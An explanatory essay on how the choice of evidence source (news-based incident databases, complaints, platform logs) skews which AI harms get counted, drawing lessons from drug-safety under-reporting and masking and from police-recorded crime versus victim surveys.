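# How the choice of evidence source skews which AI harms get noticed and counted

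## How an AI harm becomes an entry in a record

An AI harm is damage in which an artificial intelligence system played a part, such as an injury, a financial loss or a violation of rights. Nobody keeps a full count of these harms. Aviation and medicine have long-standing systems for reporting incidents, but the equivalent duties for AI are new and narrow. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) found that as of May 2026 only the European Union, California and New York had laws requiring AI-specific incident reports, with New York's taking effect in 2027. None of these laws requires the authorities to publish the reports. Anyone who wants to know which AI harms are common or growing therefore has to work from partial sources, each of which records some kinds of harm much more readily than others. The resulting difference between the harms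 in a source and the harms that occur is a selection effect.

Suppose a driverless taxi kills a pedestrian in an American city. Police respond, a regulator investigates, reporters cover the death, and it soon has an entry in an incident database built from news coverage. Now suppose an AI scribe, a program that drafts a doctor's notes from the audio of a consultation, leaves out a patient's drug allergy. Months later, another doctor reads the note and prescribes the drug. The patient falls ill, recovers and never learns why, so the case will not appear in any database built from news coverage.

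The clinic story is invented, but errors of this kind do occur. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) found that over 80% of AI-written notes were free of significant errors, while a small number contained errors that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. Ontario's auditor general reviewed tests with simulated consultations and found that AI scribes recommended by the provincial government regularly produced wrong or made-up information, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor’s AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). These findings concern errors in notes, not how many patients those errors have harmed, and a news database is a poor source for that number.

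Most knowledge of AI harms comes from four kinds of source. User reports are complaints from the people harmed or their families. In 2025, the FBI's internet crime centre received about 4,400 complaints of investment fraud that mentioned AI. Incident databases, such as the AI Incident Database and the monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, collect cases mainly from the news. Platform records are the conversation logs, automated safety flags and account bans that AI companies hold. OpenAI used such records to report in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. That figure is a prevalence, meaning the share of people, conversations or messages in which a harm or a warning sign is present. Red-team findings come from testers who try to make a system behave harmfully. Stanford HAI's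 *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, describes a safety benchmark on which every model tested did worse when testers used prompts designed to get around its safeguards.

### Six places to lose a case

Mengesha and colleagues describe the path into a public incident database as a funnel. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise AI as a cause. A record must be created, survive, and reach a person who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definitions. A harm that fails at any of these steps is missing from the count. The funnel describes news-based databases, but other sources have their own steps. For example, a harm in a company's conversation logs can be counted without a journalist, but only if a classifier flags the right conversation.

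Harms that build up slowly are the hardest to detect. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), an analysis of 1,331 child-related incidents from three public repositories, lists growing dependency, subtle persuasion and chronic emotional problems among the harms that rarely produce a distinct event to report. For example, a teenager who gradually gives up friends for a chatbot is not harmed on any particular date. The study's authors think such harms are probably under-counted, but they cannot determine by how much from incident data.

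Victims who know that something has gone wrong may still not know that AI was involved. A man wrongly arrested, for example, may have no idea that software picked him out. In Miami, according to The Washington Post's *Police seldom disclose use of facial recognition despite false arrests* (2024), police ran 2,500 facial recognition searches over four years in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests, and only 1 in 16 of the people arrested learned that the software had been used. Many of the 186 were presumably guilty (more than 50 convictions followed), and the department said it sometimes used the software for other purposes, such as finding a suspect's social media accounts. Still, an innocent person in that group had little chance of tracing the mistake to the software. In Louisiana, where police wrongly accused Quran Reid of using stolen credit cards, the detective's affidavit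 mentioned only "a credible source", and Reid learned about the software from his lawyer days into his time in jail.

The clinic case would probably end at the recording stage, if it got that far. Nabla's transcription tool, which has handled an estimated 7 million medical visits, erases the original audio for "data safety reasons", according to ABC News' *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things*. A patient who suspects that the note is wrong therefore has no recording to compare it with. In other cases, the record is missing because of a policy. The Washington Post found that the police department in Coral Springs, Florida, attached a message to each facial recognition result telling officers not to document the lead, although the department said it would disclose the lead if asked in a criminal proceeding.

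Many well-documented harms then go no further than the people or companies involved. Mengesha and colleagues cite research suggesting that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles consumer complaints. The surveys behind that figure date from 2005 to 2017, before cheap voice cloning, so it is at best a rough guide to AI-enabled scams. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases contain only what someone has reported publicly or volunteered, and that outsiders cannot analyse the incident records that developers keep internally.

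A public report may still never enter the AI Incident Database. Operators of driverless cars in the United States must report certain crashes to the federal road safety agency, and Mengesha and colleagues count 1,021 relevant crash reports for 2025. The database recorded 362 incidents of every kind that year, according to Stanford HAI. The two counts are not quite comparable, because the federal rule covers crashes in which automated driving was active shortly beforehand, whether or not it was to blame, and one crash can generate several reports. But the 362 entries also cover deepfakes, chatbots, wrongful arrests and everything else. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) note in *From Incidents to Insights* that only a very small fraction of the incidents covered by the media reach the database, nearly all of them through English-language reports.

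Finally, a report has to fit the definitions. The AI Incident Database defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event and to classify a study that reports only a pattern as an "issue". Mengesha and colleagues give a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes as one example of a harm unlikely to be included. The rule would exclude it if the only evidence were a statistical study with no identifiable applicant.

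The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* classifies an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and as a hazard if it could plausibly have led to harm. So if a bank clerk stops a customer from sending money to a scammer using a cloned voice, the near miss would normally be a hazard in the OECD's monitor but is an incident in the other database.

### From harms to counts

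The funnel leads to a simple relation between what happens and what a source records:

expected records = exposure × harm per exposure × capture probability

Exposure is the number of occasions on which the harm could have occurred, such as miles driven or conversations held. Harm per exposure is how often the harm occurs on those occasions. Capture probability is the chance that a harm of this type ends up in the source. It equals the product of the chances of passing each step, with each chance calculated only for harms that passed the earlier steps. The relation assumes one record per harm, which real databases only approximate because a single entry may cover one victim or thousands, and one event may appear twice.

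Modest differences at each step multiply into large ones. In an example with invented numbers, two harms, one conspicuous and one quiet, each occur 1,000 times. Both fit the database's definitions, so the last step removes no cases.

| Step | Conspicuous harm: chance of passing | Cases left | Quiet harm: chance of passing | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.9 | 900 | 0.5 | 500 |
| Attribution | 0.9 | 810 | 0.2 | 100 |
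| Recording | 0.9 | 729 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Disclosure | 0.5 | about 365 | 0.1 | 5 |
| Capture | 0.6 | about 219 | 0.4 | 2 |
| Scope | 1 | about 219 | 1 | 2 |

The conspicuous harm is at most five times as likely as the quiet harm to pass any single step, yet it ends up with about 109 times as many records. Someone who read only the database would mistake the quiet harm for a rare one.

The same relation shows why a rising count is hard to interpret. The AI Incident Database's total for 2025 was 55% higher than its 233 incidents for 2024. More use of AI could produce that rise even if the systems were no more dangerous, and use certainly grew. ChatGPT alone went from about 300 million weekly users in January 2025 to roughly 850 million in December. More dangerous systems could also produce the rise, as could a higher capture probability, if journalists became more interested in AI stories or contributors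 submitted more of them. The factors can also have opposite effects. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI systems, warns that public attention raises the database's count, while growing familiarity with AI may lower it because each incident attracts less coverage.

Driverless cars are a rare case in which analysts can roughly separate the factors, because companies have to report crashes whether or not journalists take an interest. Reported crashes nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that the distance driven rose from about 57 million miles to 187 million over the same period, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, based partly on milestones announced by Waymo, the largest operator. But if the 2024 estimate is right, the crash rate rose only if the true 2025 mileage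 was below about 109 million.

For most AI harms, nobody outside the companies has a usage figure comparable to miles driven. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting such denominators from the organisations that deploy the systems, because public incident databases do not contain them. Without them, an analyst can still learn something from a trend if the probability that a harm is recorded has stayed constant, since it then cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. However, whether that probability has stayed constant is usually in dispute.

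### Existence, ranking and frequency

People consult these sources to show that a harm exists, to rank harms against each other, and to estimate how common a harm is. Selection effects undermine the last two uses far more than the first.

One accurate record is enough to show that a harm exists. The Washington Post identified at least seven innocent Americans whose wrongful arrests involved facial recognition errors, and that finding holds even though the cases came to light through luck or litigation. A false record could undermine such a finding, and this is a real risk because the AI Incident Database collects public allegations and does not rule on every factual claim, as Atherton and McGregor make clear. A search that finds no records is harder to interpret, because the harm may never happen or may almost never be recorded.

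Counts can rank two harms in the wrong order if their capture probabilities differ, because the ratio between the counts equals the ratio between the true numbers of harms multiplied by the ratio between their capture probabilities. In the invented example, the quiet harm would have to be about 109 times as common as the conspicuous one for the two counts to be equal. Ranking companies by count has the same problem. In *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 incidents with corporate risk disclosures, OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company registered with the US securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. OpenAI also has an enormous number of users and gets a great deal of press, and *Whose Risks Count?* cautions that incident databases over-represent large English-speaking AI companies. OpenAI's place near the top may reflect its conduct, its size or its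 fame. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures of AI systems that act on a user's behalf, rules out using its category counts to rank risks, and one independent research site supplied more of its records than any other source.

Estimating frequency is harder still, because the analyst needs to know the capture probability, and any error in it makes the estimate wrong by the same factor. Two records of the quiet harm, divided by the true capture probability of 0.002, give the correct total of 1,000. An analyst who guessed 0.01 would get 200. Chance also matters at such low numbers. If cases are recorded independently, a source that would hold two records on average will hold none about one time in seven.

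Wrongful arrests show how wide the gap can be. Mengesha and colleagues tried to estimate how many Americans are wrongly arrested each year because of facial recognition. For 2024, they had two documented cases from a list kept by the American Civil Liberties Union. The closest measure of use was a government audit that found about 60,000 searches by seven federal agencies over several years. State and local police run most searches, and nobody systematically counts theirs. Mengesha and colleagues gave no estimate and marked the trend unclassifiable.

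## Volunteered reports in drug safety

Medicine has relied on volunteered reports of harm for more than sixty years, and researchers have repeatedly checked those reports against independent counts. Few such checks exist for AI harms, so drug safety is a good place to learn how much volunteered reports can differ from what happened.

The reporting systems grew out of the thalidomide disaster. The drug, a remedy for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects and left the market in 1961. Britain started its Yellow Card Scheme in 1964 to give early warning of side effects that clinical trials had not revealed. Trials miss side effects because they are small and short, and often leave out pregnant women, the elderly and people who take several medicines (Hoffman, Dimbil and colleagues, 2014, *The Weber Effect*). The scheme held about 3.1 million records when Roberts-Nuttall, Jones and colleagues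 (2026) downloaded its data for *An interpretable machine learning framework for adverse drug reaction prediction*.

The Yellow Card Scheme is an example of spontaneous reporting, in which a doctor, pharmacist or patient who suspects that a drug caused a reaction tells the regulator or the manufacturer. Manufacturers also report, as the law requires, and they file most of the reports in the main American database, run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), according to Arora, Jalali and Vohora (2017) in *Relevance of the Weber effect in contemporary pharmacovigilance of oncology drugs*.

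Each report records a suspicion, and people don't file reports when a drug causes no problems, so 500 reports could concern a drug taken by 1,000 patients or by 10 million. Regulators still find the reports very useful. *A stratification method based on clustering* cites a review of 228 FDA safety announcements, in which the first sign of a problem came from the agency's own report database in 38% of cases and from randomised trials in 36%.

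### How many reactions go unreported

To measure under-reporting, researchers need a second count that does not depend on volunteers. Typically a team monitors a hospital or general practice closely, lists the drug reactions it finds, and checks how many reached the reporting system. Hazell and Shakir (2006) collected 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*. In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported.

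Under-reporting varied widely between studies. In the middle half of them, 82% to 98% of reactions went unreported, leaving only 2% to 18% reported. If a regulator holds 60 reports of a reaction, they represent 1,000 cases at the median rate but about 330 or 3,000 at the ends of that range, and half of the studies fell outside it. Multiplying reports by a standard correction factor is therefore little better than guessing. The close monitoring also misses reactions that no doctor recognises, so these are absent from both counts.

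Doctors in general practice apparently report serious reactions more reliably than reactions overall. In five studies there, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In hospitals, however, the median for serious reactions was 95%. In another 19 studies, each of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, the median was 85%.

Even life-threatening reactions can go almost entirely unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin blister and peel away. The study found 674 episodes over six years, of which only 4% had reached the national monitoring programme. The same review cites a single Australian centre where staff had reported 71.6% of 81 severe skin reactions. One centre with an interest in the subject probably reports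 more diligently than a whole country's hospitals, but the gap shows how much the chance of a report depends on where the patient is treated.

### Why people do not report

The standard list of reasons why health professionals don't report adverse drug reactions dates from 1976, when the British drug-safety specialist William Inman began describing the "seven deadly sins" of non-reporting. In their current form, these are complacency, diffidence, ignorance, indifference, lethargy, financial motives, and fear or guilt. Surveys of health professionals broadly support the list. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) cites the team's earlier review, which found a strong link between under-reporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Some obstacles are as basic as not knowing how to file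 a report, which was true of about a third of health professionals in Ethiopia, according to *Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Ethiopia* (Hailu and Mohammed, 2020).

Patients give similar reasons for not reporting. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and found that the most common reason was ignorance, meaning that people did not recognise the reaction or did not know that they could report it. Between 11% and 73% of patients gave this reason, depending on the study. Others assumed that only safe drugs reach the market, found reporting too much work, thought it was the doctor's job, or saw no point because they had recovered. In all three studies that found education mattered, patients with more education were more likely to report, so a database of patients' reports probably over-represents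 them.

The surveys also have a selection problem. Only 6% of the people approached for the largest one responded, and none of the 13 surveys described the people who did not respond. People who ignore a questionnaire about reporting may well ignore the reporting form too.

Companies have different motives. A legal duty to report gets a record into the database, but the company still chooses how to describe the reaction. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites documented incidents in which manufacturers disguised the nature of reactions in their reports.

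### Patients and professionals report different things

Costa and colleagues note that professionals mostly send clinical facts, while patients describe their symptoms in more detail and explain how a reaction affected their daily lives. The two groups also report different kinds of reaction. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* (Leitzen, Dubrall and colleagues, 2021) examined 20,854 German reports from 2000 to early 2019. Serious reactions, in which the child, for example, died, went to hospital or suffered lasting disability, made up 78.7% of physicians' reports and 53.2% of reports from consumers, who were mostly patients and parents. A change in who reports can therefore make a drug look milder or more dangerous even if its effects stay the same.

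The mix of reporters varies widely between products. Among the 62 drugs in *The Weber Effect*, health professionals supplied 90% of the reports on darunavir, an HIV drug, but under 4% of those on a pill combining niacin and simvastatin. In Europe, people outside the health professions sent 57.3% of the 2021 reports on COVID-19 vaccines, against 33% for a group of comparison vaccines, according to *Disproportionality Analysis of the Five Most Widespread Neurological Effects of COVID-19 Vaccines*. Differences in raw report counts between such products therefore partly reflect differences in who reports.

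A new reporting rule can quickly change the mix of reports. Leitzen and colleagues found that German reports on children nearly doubled between 2017 and 2018, while reports of non-serious reactions rose 3.7-fold. The likely cause was a European rule that required companies to forward non-serious reports as well. *Prescribing trends and spontaneous reporting patterns of adverse drug reactions* gives the same explanation for a similar jump in reports on ADHD medicines. Anyone who saw the total without knowing about the rule could have mistaken the increase for a rise in harm to German children.

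### Attention, publicity and the age of a drug

Reporting also changes with the attention a drug receives. In Japan, company representatives visit hospitals and clinics every two to four weeks during the first six months after a launch to ask about side effects. *Bias in Spontaneous Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Japan* (Matsuda, Aoki and colleagues, 2015) followed 5,967 reactions to five drugs. For all five, the ratio of serious to non-serious reactions rose after the six months. The simplest explanation is that doctors mention minor reactions when asked, and later report mainly the serious ones. The study could not rule out that the drugs' real effects also changed as different patients began to take them.

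Matsuda and colleagues also expected doctors to lose interest in reactions that were already well known, but the evidence for this was weaker. Reactions with a prominent warning in the package insert showed no clear trend, although the share of very common reactions fell steadily for two of the five drugs.

The Weber effect is the related idea that reports on a new drug climb for about two years and then decline. J. C. P. Weber described the pattern in 1984 for seven anti-inflammatory painkillers in Britain, where official guidelines asked doctors to watch new drugs especially closely for two years. Textbooks often omit Weber's view that the decline came from reports of mild reactions, while reports of serious ones kept arriving at a fairly constant rate.

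Later studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Hoffman and colleagues examined 334,984 American reports on their 62 drugs and found that reporting typically rose for about nine months and then levelled off. Of the 42 drugs with enough data to test for a later decline, only six showed a significant one. These were raw counts, so growing sales could have hidden a fall in reports per patient. Arora and colleagues partly addressed this by using sales figures to estimate reports per thousand units sold for seven cancer drugs, none of which followed Weber's curve. The effect does sometimes appear, as *Diverging Safety Signals* found for one of three spinal muscular atrophy drugs, so it is better to check for it than to assume it.

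Stimulated reporting is a rise in reports caused by publicity or a warning, with no matching rise in harm. It can spread to similar products. After the cholesterol drug cerivastatin was withdrawn over dangerous muscle breakdown, reports of the same reaction rose for other statins. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* calls this a "ripple effect".

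How often stimulated reporting happens is less clear, because most of the studies that found it looked at one drug or one group of drugs, often after a famous scare. In *Stimulated Reporting*, Hoffman, Demakas and colleagues (2014) examined 100 drugs that had been the subject of FDA alerts. For 43 of them, they could also set a sham alert five quarters before the real one and compare reports after each. Reports rose by at least 50% after 7 of the 43 real alerts and 7 of the 43 sham ones.

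That result is good evidence against a large general effect, but it probably understates the effect somewhat, because the sham date always fell earlier in a drug's life, when reports tend to be climbing anyway. Most of the researchers also worked for AdverseEvents, Inc., a company whose business is analysing these reports. The average can also hide large jumps. In a supplement, Hoffman and colleagues list drugs whose reports of a specific reaction rose sharply after an alert, most of them for heart and blood-vessel problems.

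### The proportional reporting ratio

A report database does not contain the number of people who took each drug, so analysts compare drugs with each other inside the database. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio:

ratio = share of the drug's reports that name the reaction ÷ share of all other drugs' reports that name it

Suppose a regulator holds 200 reports on a drug, and 20 of them name liver failure, compared with 100 of 10,000 reports on other drugs. The shares are 10% and 1%, so their ratio is 10. *Impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on the spontaneous reporting and signal detection* (Montes-Grajales, Garcia-Serna and Mestres, 2023) counts a drug and a reaction as a signal if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that the excess is more than chance. A signal is only a reason to investigate, because the ratio doesn't show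 how many patients suffer the reaction.

A great strength of the ratio is that under-reporting cancels out when it affects all reports equally. If people had sent in half as many reports of every kind, the regulator would have 10 out of 100 for the drug and 50 out of 5,000 for the others, and the ratio would still be 10. Uneven reporting does not cancel out, as these variations on the example show.

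| What changes | The drug's reports naming the reaction | Other drugs' reports naming it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 10 |
| Publicity brings 60 more reports of the reaction for this drug | 80 of 260 (30.8%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | about 31 |
| Patients send 200 more reports of nausea from this drug | 20 of 400 (5%) | 100 of 10,000 (1%) | 5 |
| Publicity brings 900 more reports of the reaction for another drug | 20 of 200 (10%) | 1,000 of 10,900 (9.2%) | about 1.1 |

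The drug is equally dangerous in every row, but in the last row the signal disappears even though the reports on the drug itself are unchanged. This is called masking. Many reports of a reaction to one product make that reaction look normal, so other products that cause it no longer stand out.

The HIV drug tenofovir disoproxil, the subject of mass litigation in the United States over bone and kidney injuries, shows how much lawyers' reports can inflate a ratio. *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) searched 20.7 million American reports for drugs linked to the death of bone tissue outside the jaw. It used the reporting odds ratio, which is similar to the proportional ratio but compares odds instead of shares (in the example above, it would be 11 instead of 10). The ratio for tenofovir was 157.9, but lawyers had submitted 84.5% of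 the cases. When only health professionals' reports were counted, the ratio fell to 6.33.

Databases in Canada and Japan, which contain fewer reports solicited by law firms, gave 6.24 and 10.5. So litigation had inflated the American figure about 25-fold. But a signal remained without the lawyers' reports, so dismissing all of it as a product of litigation would also have been a mistake. Qi and colleagues stress that even the remaining association cannot prove the drug is the cause.

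The same study measured masking with 34 control drugs, such as antihistamines and statins, that have no plausible link to this kind of bone death. Their odds ratios should have been around 1, but all were below 1, with a median of 0.16, because a few heavily reported drugs had raised the background reporting rate. Removing the reports on those drugs multiplied the other estimates by about 2.35.

COVID-19 vaccines produced masking on a much larger scale. Montes-Grajales and colleagues found that 49.2% of the reports entering the World Health Organization's global database in 2021 concerned only these vaccines. They counted the signals for 35 reactions whose reporting had surged, with and without the vaccine reports, in the global, American and Japanese databases. For headache, 387 drugs gave a signal without the vaccine reports but only 221 with them, so including those reports hid 43% of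 the signals. For myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, it hid 32%. Some of the hidden signals were surely false alarms, but nobody could investigate any of them while they were hidden. The FDA's drug database was almost unaffected, because the United States has kept vaccine reports in a separate system since 1990.

Masking seems to be a smaller problem in ordinary times. In *Assessing the Extent and Impact of the Masking Effect of Disproportionality Analyses*, Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) removed the strongest masking products from the European database and uncovered 974 signals, some of them genuine, but concluded that significant masking is rare and mainly affects reactions with few reports. This is somewhat reassuring for common reactions, but detecting rare ones is a large part of the purpose of spontaneous reporting.

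### Looking for harm instead of waiting for reports

Regulators responded to these faults partly by adding active surveillance, in which investigators follow a group of people who took a drug, often through health records, to see what happens to them. The European Union did this for COVID-19 vaccines in *Rapid Safety Assessment of SARS-CoV-2 vaccines in EU Member States* (2023), which used electronic health data to complement spontaneous reports. Because investigators know how many people received the product, they can calculate the rate of a health problem and compare it with the rate among people who did not receive it.

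This matters most for harms that look like ordinary illness. If a drug raised the risk of heart attacks by a fifth, few doctors would suspect it in a particular patient, because older patients have heart attacks anyway. Health records could still reveal the excess if enough people took the drug, but they also miss some harms, because they don't include reactions that patients never see a doctor about.

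Active surveillance can also give a direct estimate of underreporting. Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues (2022) did this for two eye medicines in *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs*. They compared the number of spontaneous reports per 10,000 daily doses sold with the number of reactions found by active surveillance per 10,000 daily doses used.

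Surveillance can also help explain why reports of a drug's side effects have dropped, which may be because doctors have lost interest or because a warning worked. *Effectiveness of drug safety measures* describes a Japanese study that followed every patient who took iguratimod, an arthritis drug. Reactions were most frequent just after the launch and then declined. In a report database, this decline would have looked like the Weber effect, but the incidence itself had fallen, with a significant drop after the company introduced new safety measures.

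Volunteered reports remain useful because they pick up signals that more systematic sources miss. Roberts-Nuttall and colleagues compared Yellow Card signals with signals from clinical trials and drug labels, grouping both sets by broad part of the body. Only 17.6% of the signals appeared in both. Of the rest, somewhat more appeared only in the trials and labels, but a large share appeared only in the Yellow Card data. The comparison treated missing data as the absence of a signal, which probably makes the overlap look smaller than it is.

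### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Complaints about AI chatbots are also volunteered, so publicity or a new reporting law can raise their number. Masking can occur too. If analysts ranked AI products by the share of complaints that mention self-harm, publicity about one chatbot would raise the average and make the others look safer.

The methods for correcting the record carry over less well, because they rely on features of drugs that AI systems lack. A tablet of tenofovir contains the same compound this year as last year, so analysts can add together reports from both years. But a company can replace the model behind a chatbot, or change its instructions and filters, without renaming the product, and one version can respond very differently to two users. Before calculating a reporting ratio, an analyst would have to decide which complaints concern the same product, and outsiders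 often lack the information to do so.

Drugs also come in doses, so investigators can check whether patients on higher doses have more reactions, and Contreras-Salinas and colleagues could use daily doses to put two very different sources on one scale. Hours of use or numbers of messages could serve as the dose for AI, but an hour of help with homework is not equivalent to an hour of conversation about suicide.

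Drug regulators also have the advantage of shared definitions. They code reactions with an international dictionary of more than 25,000 standard terms, though even that is sometimes too coarse. It has no separate term for the bone disease that Qi and colleagues studied, so they had to set aside 9,804 reports that probably concerned the jaw. AI incident databases differ even on whether a near miss counts as an incident.

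The most serious gap is that AI has no general equivalent of the prescription record. Pharmacies, insurers and health services know who received a drug, and the same patients' medical records show what happened to them later. Both kinds of record exist independently of the manufacturer. With a consumer chatbot, the company holds the record of use, while any harm shows up in the files of a hospital, a school or the police, and usually nothing links the two. AI tools inside hospitals are a partial exception. A hospital could note in each patient's record whether an AI scribe drafted the consultation notes, and later check whether those patients had more medication errors than other patients.

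## Police records and victim surveys

Crime has no equivalent of the prescription record either, because nobody keeps a list of everyone a burglar or mugger might have targeted. Criminologists instead ask a random sample of the population whether they have been victims of crime and whether the police found out. They call crime that never enters official records the dark figure, and they measure it mainly through these victim surveys.

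The US National Crime Victimization Survey dates from the early 1970s and interviews people aged 12 or older about the previous six months. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews around 35,000 people aged 16 or older each year about the previous twelve months. Researchers have often estimated the dark figure of unrecorded crime by subtracting the police count from the survey estimate. *Conflicting trends in violent crime measured by police recorded crime* (Francis and Walby, 2025) argues that this is too simple, because surveys also miss crimes, including some that the police know about.

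### What American victims report

The police learned of about 48% of violent crimes and 30% of property crimes in 2024, according to interviews with victims reported in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, the annual report of the US Bureau of Justice Statistics (Tapp and Coen, 2025).

| Type of crime | Reported to police, 2023 | Reported to police, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| All violent crime (without homicide) | 44.7% | 47.9% |
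| Rape or sexual assault | 46.0% | 23.6% |
| Robbery | 42.4% | 73.4% |
| Aggravated assault | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Simple assault | 40.9% | 40.4% |
| All property crime | 29.9% | 30.5% |
| Motor vehicle theft | 72.4% | 75.0% |
| Burglary or trespassing | 42.7% | 40.7% |
| Other theft | 24.8% | 25.4% |

Victims report vehicle theft at a high rate partly because insurers usually want a police report before they pay. Victims who don't report a crime may fear reprisals, think the police would not help, or consider the crime too trivial or too personal. The police learned of 22% of violent crimes against 12- to 17-year-olds, compared with 58% of those against people aged 65 or older.

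These differences distort the mix of crimes that the police see. According to the survey, other thefts were nearly 13 times as common as vehicle thefts in 2024, but only about four times as common among crimes reported to the police.

The large changes for robbery and rape between 2023 and 2024 are hard to believe, even though both are statistically significant. The Bureau gave half of its 2024 sample a new questionnaire, so these figures come from only the other half. The share of serious violence reported to the police also jumped, most likely because of the smaller sample, according to the crime analyst Jeff Asher in *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*. The overall figures for violent and property crime are based on more cases and are much steadier.

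### Why places and years are hard to compare

Police figures depend on both the amount of crime and the chance that a crime gets recorded:

recorded rate = true rate × recording rate

The recording rate is the capture probability for crime, meaning the chance that a crime enters police records. It depends on whether the victim reports the crime and whether the officer records it as one. Recorded crime is the true amount of crime multiplied by this rate. Statisticians call this a multiplicative error model, because the error grows in proportion to the true amount.

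Pina-Sánchez, Buil-Gil and colleagues, in *The Impact of Measurement Error in Models Using Police Recorded Crime Rates*, checked the model against data from 42 police forces in England and Wales. They compared the number of vehicle thefts, bicycle thefts and home burglaries each force recorded in 2011/12 with the crime survey's estimate. On average, the police recorded 34.7% of the survey estimate, with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points between forces.

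A spread that large makes comparisons between places unreliable. If two areas each had 100 of these crimes per 1,000 households, a force one standard deviation below the average would record about 28 of them, and a force one standard deviation above it would record about 42. The second area would appear to have 50% more crime than the first, even though both had the same amount. The real differences in recording are probably somewhat smaller, because the survey's estimates, based on only about 1,100 interviews in each area, also contain errors.

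The model also affects research that uses recorded crime to explain something else, such as fear of crime. If the police record 34.7% of crimes everywhere, each recorded crime stands for nearly three real ones, so the estimated effect of one crime comes out nearly three times too large. Pina-Sánchez and colleagues recommend taking the logarithm of crime rates, which turns the multiplication into an addition:

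log(recorded rate) = log(true rate) + log(recording rate)

If researchers use the logarithm of police-recorded crime, a constant recording rate shifts every area by the same amount and doesn't change the estimated relationship. Taking the logarithm does not help if researchers are comparing kinds of area where recording is better in some than in others.

Trends are also reliable only while the recording rate stays constant. If the actual number of burglaries falls by 10% while the recording rate rises from 35% to 42%, the number of recorded burglaries rises by 8%.

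Comparing police records with a victim survey can show whether the records have the direction of a trend right. In the United States, both sources show that crime fell in 2025, but by different amounts. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports that serious violence, which excludes simple assault, fell by 25% in the survey. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), which uses police data, put the fall in violent crime at 9.3%. The survey's margin of error is wide enough to include the FBI's figure, so the gap could be due to chance.

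### Recorded crime as a measure of police work

The recording rate also depends on the police. When there are more officers, victims may be more likely to report a crime and the police more likely to record it. *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police* (Levitt, 1998) estimated this effect in three ways. Two used victim surveys, including surveys from 26 American cities. The third compared the number of other crimes with the number of murders, assuming that the police learn of nearly every murder however many officers there are.

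Averaged over the three methods, each additional officer was associated with about five more reports of serious crimes that would otherwise have gone unreported. So if a new officer prevented five crimes and prompted five extra reports, the recorded total would not change, and the officer would appear to have had no effect. But the evidence for this increase in reporting is fairly weak. Levitt's estimates were almost always in the same direction but only sometimes statistically significant. In the comparison of cities, the largest effect was for household theft, where 10% more officers would raise the share reported from 26.0% to 26.4%.

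Police work affects the number of recorded offences much more when there is no complainant. Someone who buys drugs does not report it, so the offence enters the records only if officers go looking. The number of accounts that an AI company bans similarly depends on how hard the company looks.

Records of offences that police find on patrol can be self-confirming. Two districts may have the same number of drug offences even though past patrols recorded 60 in one and 40 in the other. If the police divide next year's patrols 60 to 40, and each patrol finds the same number of offences, the new records will again split 60 to 40. Repeating this for more years will not correct the error. If the police instead send every extra patrol to the district with more records, the gap grows.

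Kristian Lum and William Isaac tested this with real records in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016). They ran the drug crimes that police in Oakland, California, recorded in 2010 through the published algorithm of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will occur so that police can patrol there. For comparison, they combined a national survey of drug use with data on Oakland's population to estimate how many drug users lived in each part of the city.

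Recorded drug crimes were concentrated in a few districts, mostly poor and non-white, while estimated drug use was spread across the city. The algorithm would have sent officers back to the districts where they had already made most of their drug arrests. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in the two groups. When Lum and Isaac simulated officers finding extra crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, it predicted even more crime in those places.

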